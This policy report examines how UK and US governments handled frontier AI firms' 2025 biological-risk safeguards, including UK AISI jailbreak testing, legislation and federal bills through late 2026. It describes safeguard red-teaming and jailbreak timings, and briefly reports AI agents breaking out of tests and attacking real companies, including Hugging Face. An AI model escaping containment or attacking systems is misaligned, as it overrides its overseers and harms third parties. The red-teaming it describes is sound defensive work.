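The safeguards may also have made government action look unnecessary. Each company announced a possible danger together with its measures against it, whereas Mythos exposed flaws in other people's systems that Anthropic could not repair alone. That gave officials a practical reason to get involved in April 2026. In 2025 they had no such reason unless they doubted that the companies' safeguards worked. The government could judge whether they did, since its testers had early access to the models. If CAISI did reach a view on the models' biological ability, the new committee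 chairs could ask to see it.

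## How did the UK government respond?

The British government responded mainly by testing the companies' safeguards. Starting in May 2025, its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) spent months trying to break the protections OpenAI was building for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and did similar work with Anthropic. In July 2024 ministers had promised a law on the most powerful AI models, but they had not introduced one by the end of November 2026. The institute could therefore advise the companies but could not make them submit a model or block its release.

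### The new name and the company agreements

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, days after Vice President Vance dismissed worries about safety at the Paris summit. Kyle said the institute's work would not change. According to the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on serious security risks, with chemical and biological weapons listed first, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech.

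Ten days later, Kyle argued in a written statement to Parliament (*AI Security Institute*, 2025) that the new name better described what the team had always done. He was right about biology, since the institute had published scores on biology tasks in 2024. The institute also gained a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which runs the country's chemical and biological defence site at Porton Down. Kyle promised that the institute would test models from any country, open or closed. It can download and test open-weight models without permission, but it needs the developer's consent to test a closed model before release.

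On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic, mostly about growth. They planned to share ideas on using AI in public services and science, and Dario Amodei said Anthropic would keep working with the institute to evaluate AI capabilities. On 21 July 2025, four days after OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the government signed a similar memorandum with OpenAI, covering public services, infrastructure investment and sharing technical information with the institute. The timing was probably a coincidence, because such agreements take longer than four days to negotiate. Neither agreement gave the institute a right to test models.

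The government was now in the awkward position of wanting these companies' investment and help with public services while its own institute looked for faults in their products. No evidence has emerged that this made the tests less rigorous.

### How the institute tested the safeguards

OpenAI described the work in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, published on 12 September 2025. It gave the institute's testers prototypes of its safeguards, models with some of the guardrails removed, its internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off account bans and some other protections so that the testers could examine one layer at a time and continue after attempts that might have got an ordinary user banned.

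The two teams met about once a week from May until GPT-5 came out in August. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers tried again. The testing produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed the product, changed how it enforced its rules, and retrained its classifiers. These changes are probably the clearest effect any government had on the safeguards behind the 2025 declarations.

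OpenAI reported that, in the institute's view, the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end of testing, developing a new universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques, and the testers set off many warnings in the process. OpenAI would probably have noticed an ordinary attacker doing the same and closed their account. This protection depends on OpenAI's staff acting on the warnings, which the institute cannot check from day to day. The assessment is OpenAI's summary of the institute's opinion, although the institute welcomed the summary and directed readers to it.

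The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes Anthropic giving the institute's testers the same kind of deep access, including tools and details of its safeguards that it does not publish. Anthropic had also relied on the British and American institutes for its evidence on chemical weapons. Neither the company's test results on chemical weapons nor the government's are public.

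### How much harder the safeguards became to break

In its December 2025 trends report, the AI Security Institute published how long its specialists had needed to find a universal jailbreak. The table gives the four comparisons.

| What the institute compared | Less time | More time |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, on biological misuse | 10 minutes (older model) | More than 7 hours (newer model) |
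| Two recent models from different companies, on biological misuse | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| The same model, on different kinds of request | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological) |
| Open-weight and well-defended closed models | 20 minutes (open-weight) | 5 hours (closed) |

The biggest change was in the first comparison. The specialists broke the older model with a publicly known weakness, but they had to invent an attack for the newer one, which took about 40 times as long. Once broken, the older model complied with 98% of the harmful requests and the newer one with 89%. The institute credited extra safeguards that several companies had added, including better safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repairs. Anthropic and OpenAI adopted all three around the time of their declarations, but the institute did not name the models, so outsiders cannot confirm that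 the improvement was in those companies' models.

One pair of models cannot establish a general rate of progress, and the other comparisons suggest there wasn't one. Safeguards improved where companies had worked on them, mostly in biology. A model's general ability made little difference, explaining only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attacks in a public competition.

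The institute had also found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. These jailbreaks let its specialists get forbidden answers nearly as accurate as an unguarded model's. At the launch of Opus 4, Anthropic had argued that jailbreaks tend to make a model's answers worse. The two claims may concern different systems, but the institute's finding weakens one of Anthropic's reasons for tolerating a working jailbreak on some days of the year. Seven hours is only about one working day for a specialist, though the institute expected a novice to take far longer.

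The institute argued that strong safeguards on the most capable systems could delay the point at which dangerous help becomes cheap and easy to find, though it did not claim they would prevent all misuse. It also cited outside estimates that open-weight models were four to eight months behind closed ones. If that gap holds for biology, good safeguards on a new closed model give the public about half a year before open-weight models catch up.

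These figures don't identify whose model lasted 30 minutes and whose lasted five hours. The institute said it wanted to show trends, not compare developers. It may also have had to withhold the names, because a company that expected a public ranking might stop sharing its prototypes. But the names would be useful to customers, and to members of Parliament deciding whether the weaker company needed a legal duty.

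### The bill that never arrived

In the King's Speech that opened Parliament in July 2024, the new Labour government promised to seek legislation that would "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, press reports indicated that the bill would make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn the AI Safety Institute into an arm's-length body, with some independence from ministers.

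If such a law had been in force in the summer of 2025, it would probably have covered Anthropic and OpenAI's commitments at the Seoul summit. A British authority could then have acted if either company had ignored its own framework. The companies would still have chosen their own thresholds, unless ministers had gone beyond those commitments.

The government repeatedly delayed its planned AI bill. According to *The upcoming King's Speech*, a Computer Weekly opinion article from spring 2026, a draft was supposed to be ready at the end of 2024, and people then expected a consultation in autumn 2025, but neither had appeared. In February 2025 the press reported that ministers were holding the bill back, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. In June, between the Anthropic and OpenAI declarations, further reports said that Kyle now wanted one comprehensive bill in the next session,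 covering copyright as well as safety.

Ministers publicly argued that existing regulators should deal with AI at the point where people use it. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, thought this approach adaptable but warned that many regulators lack the money, powers and technical knowledge to carry it out. The approach suits a tool that reads hospital scans, because a medical regulator already exists, but it works poorly for biological misuse. The police can arrest someone who plots an attack with a chatbot's help, but no British regulator is responsible for whether the chatbot should have helped. The government seems to have accepted part of this, since the Computer Weekly article listed frontier AI among the subjects on which the government had indicated that new legislation was needed.

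Ministers also talked about growth. When the Commons debated AI safety on 10 December 2025, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, opened his reply with the country's future prosperity and the government's new AI growth zones, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI safety* (2025). Seven weeks later, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government in a Lords debate on superintelligence, likewise began with the benefits for science, public services and the economy, as Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records. Narayan presented safety as compatible with growth. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, he told a committee in 2026 that Britain would capture the benefits of AI only if people trusted it enough to adopt it. Supporters of a law agree that adoption depends on trust, but argue that people need enforceable rules before they will trust AI.

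### Can testing by agreement do the job?

The work on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 is the best evidence for the government's approach. OpenAI let officials see how its defences worked, and it repaired faults while the products were still in development. A regulator with a legal right of access might have received less, because companies tend to have lawyers deal with inspectors who can punish them. Kyle made the related argument in his statement that the government could run scientifically informed tests by working with the companies.

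Britain also has limited reach. Companies headquartered in the United States or China make most of the leading models. A British ban could keep a model off the British market, but someone abroad could still use it to plan an attack, and the pathogen could spread to Britain. The institute's expertise gives it influence beyond British jurisdiction, and the government has funded that expertise. An Associated Press story published by WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, put the budget of the institute's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's.

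The institute's access to models depends on the companies' willingness to provide it. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the companies agreed to submit new models to the institute. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that, within months, the Commons science committee found the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release. According to its statement on WiredGov, the committee wanted the next government to name any company that refused. The parliamentarians who complained about Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 could likewise appeal only to the company's promises.

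Access seems to have lapsed again later. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, from October 2026, reported that the institute had "once again" received major American models before their release, but did not say when or why access had stopped. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) attributed the new round of evaluations to work with leading developers and the US government. That suggests the institute may now need the US government's goodwill as well as the companies'.

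A voluntary system also has no procedure for resolving a serious disagreement. If the institute had concluded in July 2025 that ChatGPT agent's safeguards were too weak, it could have told OpenAI, but OpenAI could still have released the product. No public evidence shows that this happened with any of the declared models. Both companies were strengthening their safeguards that summer and had reason to welcome the institute's findings, so the arrangement was never tested by a company that wanted to ignore them.

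### The calls for a law in late 2026

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, but the bill made no progress, and the government's AI update of 7 September listed no legislation on frontier AI. On the same day the Business and Trade Committee (2026), a group of MPs, complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed until that week. He had then offered a date when members would be away. The delay matters because the institute relies on company cooperation and publishes anonymous results, so it needs some other form of accountability, such as scrutiny by Parliament.

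A week later, on 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* linked the renewed interest to the summer's incidents, in which AI agents had broken out of tests and attacked real companies. Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced a private member's bill to ban superintelligent AI, but such bills rarely become law without government support, and his had none. The bill would not have covered the 2025 models in any case, because it defines superintelligence by a system's ability to overcome human authorities (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). A chatbot that helped a novice make a pathogen would fall outside that definition.

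Ministers kept their options open. Narayan (2026) wrote to the business committee's chair, Liam Byrne, on 23 September that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In a speech on 12 October he went a little further, promising to "legislate wherever necessary" and telling developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, replied that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that even the proposed incident reporting might apply only to operators of essential services that are attacked, not to AI companies.

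Byrne's committee, by then renamed, opened a longer inquiry that week and questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about their work with the institute. Its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), appeared on 18 November. The MPs praised the institute but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety. They listed ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of agreed thresholds for acceptable risk. They also cited an October warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about rogue actors' interest in using AI for biological weapons.

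The committee wants an AI safety and security bill in the next session of Parliament. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the bill would create a regulator separate from the institute. The regulator could require independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause risky training, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service already on sale. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, and the institute would supply the technical evidence.

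Keeping the institute separate from a regulator is sensible, because a company could still show the institute its prototypes without giving them directly to the body that might penalise it. The company could not be sure that the regulator would learn nothing about them, though, because the institute's evidence would inform the rules. A regulator would also have found the biological cases of 2025 difficult. It would have had the same inconclusive tests as Anthropic and OpenAI, and would have needed its own rule for what to do when nobody can rule out a danger.

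On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that humans must keep control of AI. He cited a letter in which the institute advised him that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, though this remained highly uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quoted another passage, in which the institute found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

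Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed four international principles, covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Byrne asked whether the AI companies would accept such principles, claiming that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham then suggested that independent experts might work inside the companies.

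Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Meanwhile, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluating their models. The government has also put another £500 million into a package that includes testing frontier AI, defending against cyberattacks and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It named only one bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens the rules for essential services, data centres and IT providers. As described in that document, the bill would not require developers to submit models for biological testing.

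## Did company practice delay legal duties or shape them?

Britain still had no law on frontier AI at the end of November 2026, but the European Union and three American states had each passed one. The American laws turned much of what Anthropic and OpenAI already did voluntarily into legal duties. Judging by the order of events, the companies' rules shaped these laws much more than they delayed them, but also limited what the first laws required.

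### The duties that followed

Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta compared the EU code and the three state laws in *Toward a Federal Framework*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. All four list help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks a developer must manage.

| Law | Who it covers | Duties that bear on biological risk | Who enforces it | Start |
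|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Developers of models trained with at least 10^25 operations, and of any others the EU's AI Office designates | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents, keep the model secure | European Commission, through the AI Office | Duties 2 August 2025, fines 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk tests at release, report incidents within 15 days | State attorney general | 1 January 2026 |
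| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Developers of the largest models, and their auditors | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, pass a yearly independent audit | State of Illinois | Approved in 2026 |

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets the four broad duties in the table. The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to carry them out. A company that declines to sign the code must show that it meets the duties in some other way. Signatories must bring in outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company cannot find suitable experts. The industry objected that this requirement went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired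 the code's working group on reducing risk, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

California's law was the first in the United States aimed at frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after he had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047 (Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025)). An analysis for the California Assembly called the new bill "very light-touch". New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed a weaker version that December. Illinois followed in 2026 and was the first of the three to require audits.

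California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum would be $300 million, so only the European fine is large enough to influence whether to delay a release.

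### What legislators copied and what they added

| Duty | What Anthropic and OpenAI already did in 2025 | Copied or new |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Both had published one since 2023 | Copied |
| Publish test results with each model | Both issued system cards | Copied |
| Protect the model's weights | Both promised this, with more detail from Anthropic | Copied |
| Report serious incidents | Both disclosed some problems when they chose to | Copied, with a deadline and a public authority to report to |
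| Obey the published framework | Both promised to, but could not be penalised for failing | New |
| Submit to an independent audit | Anthropic had a yearly outside check on procedure, and OpenAI promised security audits | New in Illinois, optional in California and New York |
| Pay fines | Neither company faced any | New |

California's legislators acknowledged that SB 53 drew on company practice. They wrote in its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice". They added that reporting had to become compulsory because not all developers reported consistently or fully enough. A developer can meet the duty to report on a new model by publishing a system card.

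Legislators also borrowed the idea of uplift. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A model can create such a risk by giving "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon. The definition excludes information available in much the same form from a source other than a large general-purpose model. Anthropic and OpenAI had used nearly the same baseline for uplift.

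SB 53 borrowed from company practice, but the borrowing did not extend to the two dangers that the 2025 safeguards addressed. Anthropic built ASL-3 to stop universal jailbreaks and the theft of its model weights. SB 53 requires a developer to report a theft only if it leads to death or injury, and a jailbreak only once serious harm has followed. California would therefore learn of a stolen model only after an attack.

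### Whether these laws would have required the declarations

Only one of the four laws, the EU's, was in force for any of the declarations. Its duties began on 2 August 2025, after the releases of Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent and five days before GPT-5's. GPT-5 was almost certainly large enough for the rules to apply, so OpenAI had a legal duty to assess and reduce the model's serious risks in Europe. But the company could decide for itself whether to call the model High, and the Commission could not fine anyone for another year.

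If the American laws had already been in force, they might not have applied either. Caroli and Mehta reported that in May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computation goes into each model, listed only three models above 10^26 operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. None of the three declared systems was on the list. Epoch's figures are outside estimates, since developers rarely publish their own, and SB 53 also counts any later training a developer does on a model. Still, a law that applies only above a computing threshold may not cover a model that its own developer is worried about. The EU's lower threshold would have covered about fifteen more models.

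If SB 53 had covered all three systems, it would have bound Anthropic and OpenAI differently, because each would have had to follow its own framework. Anthropic's policy required it to assume that a capability was present if it could not rule it out. Releasing Opus 4 without ASL-3 safeguards would therefore have broken the policy, and California could have taken the company to court. OpenAI's framework had no such requirement and left the decision to the company's judgement, so OpenAI could have placed ChatGPT agent below High and still complied.

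SB 53 is therefore hardest on companies that make precise promises. A developer that wants to avoid legal trouble can write a vaguer framework or change a precise one. It has to publish any significant change, with its reasons, within 30 days, which could be after it has released the model that prompted the change. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause. It gave other reasons for the change, and there is no evidence the law prompted it. But the law allowed the change as long as Anthropic explained it publicly.

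SB 53 would have mattered more to xAI. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 was above the law's computing cutoff, and Caroli and Mehta count xAI among the companies covered. If the law had been in force in July 2025, xAI would have had to summarise its tests for catastrophic risk when it released the model, about six weeks earlier than it did. It would also have needed a published framework with thresholds. California could not have told xAI which safeguards to use, but outsiders would have known on release day whether a model with such strong virology scores had any.

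An early version of New York's bill came closest to requiring safeguards, because it would have barred developers from releasing high-risk models in the state. Legislators removed that ban from the final text, along with mandatory outside evaluations and whistleblower protections.

### What the companies asked for

Anthropic and OpenAI both said they wanted one national standard, but in 2025 they differed on state AI laws. In March, two months before the first declaration, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from those laws and proposed a voluntary partnership between developers and the federal government. In June, Anthropic opposed the moratorium on state laws.

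Amodei's case against the moratorium included a reason for turning company practice into law. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, he noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published information about their safety testing, but argued that a law might become necessary because companies' incentive to be open could change as their models became more powerful. This argument applied to Anthropic as well as its rivals. In August 2025, xAI provided an example of how late such information could come when nobody required it.

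Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September, saying that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington" (The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*). In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), the company praised the law for letting developers choose how to carry out their safety measures. Other developers were less keen, and Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* described the industry as divided.

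By June 2026 both companies were asking for more than disclosure. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law based on the California, New York and Illinois laws, with compulsory evaluations and audits. In exchange, Congress would override state laws on frontier safety, according to the AI commentator thezvi, who thought in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that this could be acceptable if the details were good. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized those details, finding that several of OpenAI's main proposals, including the evaluations and audits, depended on groundwork that the blueprint did not spell out. If Congress overrode state laws first and the groundwork took years, developers would face fewer duties in the meantime.

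Anthropic supported such a trade only on strict terms. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient" and that Congress should not override state laws without passing a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal.

OpenAI went further in September, after its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that the situation called for "more than voluntary commitments" and asked Congress for mandatory national rules. Until then, he wanted states to adopt similar laws that Congress could later make national, an approach he called "reverse federalism". He listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws OpenAI had supported, and added four California bills. He acknowledged that OpenAI had declined to endorse some of the bills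 it now backed.

One of the four, AB 1864, concerned biology directly. It would make companies that sell synthetic DNA, or machines for making it, follow federal screening standards. Six days later, on 15 September, OpenAI endorsed three bipartisan bills in Congress that it said would help prevent AI from accelerating the threat of biological weapons (The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats*). Portfolio's *Új fronton lépett az OpenAI* (2026), a Hungarian report, explained what they would do:

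- The SCALE Biology Act would have NIST, the government's standards agency, develop ways to measure biological data and guidance on the safe development of biotechnology.
- The AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act would have NIST set standards so that AI researchers can use biological data from federally funded work.
- The Web of Biological Data Act would have the Energy Department build a central system for access to such data.

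Richard Johnson, who leads OpenAI's work on national security risks, said that the data and standards would make it possible to keep measuring changes in models' biological abilities. Better measurement would have helped both companies in 2025. But the bills as Portfolio described them would place duties on federal agencies and none on AI developers, and AB 1864 would bind DNA suppliers, so OpenAI gave up little by supporting any of them. The same day, OpenAI also endorsed part of another bill, the FRONTIER Act. That endorsement was more significant because that part would require leading AI companies to let independent evaluators assess their models' safety.

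### The argument that self-regulation delays laws

Legislators have less reason to push for a law when companies already test their models and add safeguards. Voluntary rules can therefore postpone legal ones, and companies may adopt them partly for that reason. In discussing government reviews, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, argues that voluntary testing cannot replace national security oversight. Anthropic chose to release Claude Mythos only to vetted organisations. Caroli and Mehta wrote that this outcome depended "entirely on the disposition of the developer", since no authority could have compelled it.

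Some of the record fits this argument. OpenAI's March 2025 proposal offered voluntary cooperation while asking for protection from state laws. British ministers defended voluntary testing while their promised bill did not appear. In September 2026, while senators were negotiating over a compulsory federal law, President Trump signed a legally unenforceable accord with six companies.

The dates of the laws mostly count against the idea that company practice delayed legal duties, though. Anthropic and OpenAI published their frameworks in 2023, and the EU passed the AI Act the following year. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, when both companies already had frameworks. Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security" while smaller ones became just as dangerous, not that company frameworks were enough.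 He signed SB 53 four months after Anthropic released Opus 4. If the declarations had persuaded California's legislators that no law was necessary, they would probably have dropped the bill in the summer of 2025.

Federal politicians who resisted a law also gave other reasons. Supporters of the moratorium argued that state rules would slow American companies and help China. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (September 2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had said AI legislation could not be rushed, and that Trump had called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Neither man cited the companies' safeguards. This evidence is not conclusive, because politicians do not always give their real reasons. But those who say self-regulation caused the delay need to explain why opponents of a law so rarely mentioned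 self-regulation.

Self-regulation may also have delayed legal duties because it worked. After Mythos, Washington became interested in testing models before release, and after the Hugging Face attack, members of Congress proposed many more bills. There was no comparable incident in biology. If the 2025 safeguards helped to prevent one, they also reduced the pressure for a law. That would be a good reason to keep the safeguards and not to wait for an incident before making them compulsory.

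### The argument that it gives legislators tested rules

Anthropic has argued that company rules can serve as a model for law, and Lehane's "reverse federalism" extends the idea from companies to states. Amodei's June 2025 proposal would have required every developer of powerful models to do roughly what the leading three already did. Anthropic published a model transparency framework for legislators at any level during that summer's debates on the state bills. Legislators who adopt rules that some companies already follow can be fairly confident that others can follow them too.

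SB 53's findings and its clause on system cards are direct evidence that company practice influenced the law. Caroli and Mehta found the same pattern more widely, with the strictest state bills failing and modest ones that resembled industry practice passing. But they described companies and governments influencing each other. President Biden's 2023 order supplied the 10^26 computing threshold, and many of the same academics and campaigners worked on both the European code and the American bills. SB 53's official backers were three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

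The 2023 frameworks influenced these laws much more clearly than the 2025 declarations did. SB 53 began in the legislature in January 2025, and New York's Senate approved the RAISE Act only weeks after Opus 4's release, so legislators cannot have been waiting to see how the safeguards performed. No one appears to have cited the declarations as a reason for either law, although by September Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had shown that a developer could apply costly biological safeguards and still release its model.

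Company practice had been "tested" only in the sense that companies had shown they could publish frameworks and system cards. Experience had not shown that these documents reduce the risk of an attack. Caroli and Mehta cited a review by SaferAI, a non-profit, in which the best company scored only 34% for risk management, and warned that the measures with the widest support were only a "minimum common denominator".

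Company practice also seems to have influenced what legislators left out. A requirement for outside evaluation entered SB 53 in July 2025 and disappeared from the final text. It also dropped out of the RAISE Act after fierce opposition, and companies now only have to say whether they used outside evaluators. Caroli and Mehta suggested that other states converged on California's mild version once it was settled. This "lock-in" supports a weaker version of the argument about delay, in which legislators went ahead with laws but put off the requirements that companies were not already meeting.

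Illinois is the main exception. It required independent audits after California and New York had backed away from doing so, and both leading developers supported its bill. That is encouraging, but it also suggests that stricter duties pass more easily once the largest companies accept them.

### Whether such laws protect the largest companies

Critics usually object that rules modelled on Anthropic's and OpenAI's practice favour those two companies. Both already have classifiers, security teams and staff who write system cards, while a new competitor would have to pay for all of these before it had much revenue. Sacks made this charge against Anthropic in 2025. When OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to add to SB 53, Fortune (2026) raised the possibility that the company was trying to use regulation to keep competitors out. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai noted that Anthropic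 tells investors its early compliance is an advantage.

Lehane replied that the rules should apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, not to start-ups or researchers. He also argued that frontier companies now largely write their own rules, so public standards would reduce their power. Existing laws support the first point. SB 53's main duties begin at $500 million in yearly revenue, and fines are capped at 0.2% of that per violation. The companies most likely to find the rules burdensome are large rivals that have published less, such as xAI.

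A threshold that protects small companies also leaves their models unregulated. A developer with modest revenue could release an open-weight model with strong biological abilities and have few or no duties under California's law. California's legislators openly accepted this, finding that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Michigan has considered a bill with much lower cost thresholds, apparently aimed at cheap but capable models like DeepSeek's R1. That bill would cover more of the danger, but it would also be more open to the charge of protecting large companies.

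Federal preemption offers large companies their largest potential gain. Replacing several stronger state laws with one weak national law would save them money and could also lower the standard they must meet.

### The federal bills of late 2026

Members of Congress had been working on such a trade for more than a year. In October 2025 Dean Ball, who had recently left government, proposed requiring transparency from frontier developers and limiting several kinds of state AI law for three years (Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*). In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo independent audits, and would suspend state laws on model development for three years (ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish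 federal regulation of AI* (2026)). The draft would also give CAISI $100 million a year, about ten times its reported budget (FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*).

Congress had passed none of these proposals by 1 December 2026. The table gives the main ones.

| Proposal | Status at 1 December 2026 | Who could stop a model, and when |
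|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | In the House since the summer, now under revision | The commerce secretary, for "an imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Senate draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Under negotiation in September, with no published text then | The government, if it judged a model unsafe. The company could appeal to a federal court |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft, confirmed by the company on 16 October | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request, for an imminent risk of mass harm |
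| American AI Security Act | Introduced in the House on 10 November and sent to two committees | The NSA, whose recommendations a developer would generally have to carry out before release |
| OpenAI's three biological data bills | Before Congress in September | Nobody |

Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act has attracted the widest support of these, with 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. Lau and colleagues reported that Trahan was rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than its own rules. Obernolte had not agreed, and she might go ahead without him. Under her version, Illinois could keep its audits if they were stricter than the federal ones.

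The Senate negotiators want to give developers a legal duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Stan (2026) wrote in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* that Ted Cruz, a Republican who sponsored the moratorium in 2025, was working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. The draft would still override state laws, and the negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests.

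Anthropic's draft would require companies to test their models, publish the results and open themselves to evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. Companies could pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it. The government could then ask a judge to halt the model, but only if a foreseeable disaster was imminent that would kill or badly hurt over 50 people or cause losses above $1 billion. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico, reported that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The figures match SB 53's, but SB 53 also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

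Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would be the only federal agency that could halt a model, and it would need a judge's order. Four months earlier, the department had used export controls to make Anthropic shut down two models, and it did not publish its evidence. Requiring a judge's order would be a reasonable protection against a repeat, but a court hearing takes time, and the draft would allow one only when the danger was already imminent.

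The draft would also replace state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports (Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*). In its Advanced AI Framework that June, Anthropic (2026) wrote that states should keep full power to legislate "absent a strong federal law". These positions are consistent only if the draft counts as a strong federal law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. In early November the draft was still a private proposal, competing with several others (Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026)).

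The American AI Security Act would make the biggest change for biology. Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, want developers to give the NSA access to their most capable models before release, and again after any substantial change. Reviewers would check whether the models could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. They would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30, and the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. MeriTalk reported Gottheimer's view that outside testers are useful to developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

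Of these proposals, only the American AI Security Act could plausibly have forced a company to add safeguards in 2025. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both depend on an imminent catastrophe, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claimed that its models posed one. The NSA would not have to meet that test before recommending safeguards. But 60 days is too short for a laboratory trial with novices, so reviewers would have had to rely on quicker tests like the ones that left Anthropic and OpenAI unsure. The value of the review would depend on whether the NSA, like Anthropic in 2025, treated a danger it could not rule out as a reason for safeguards.

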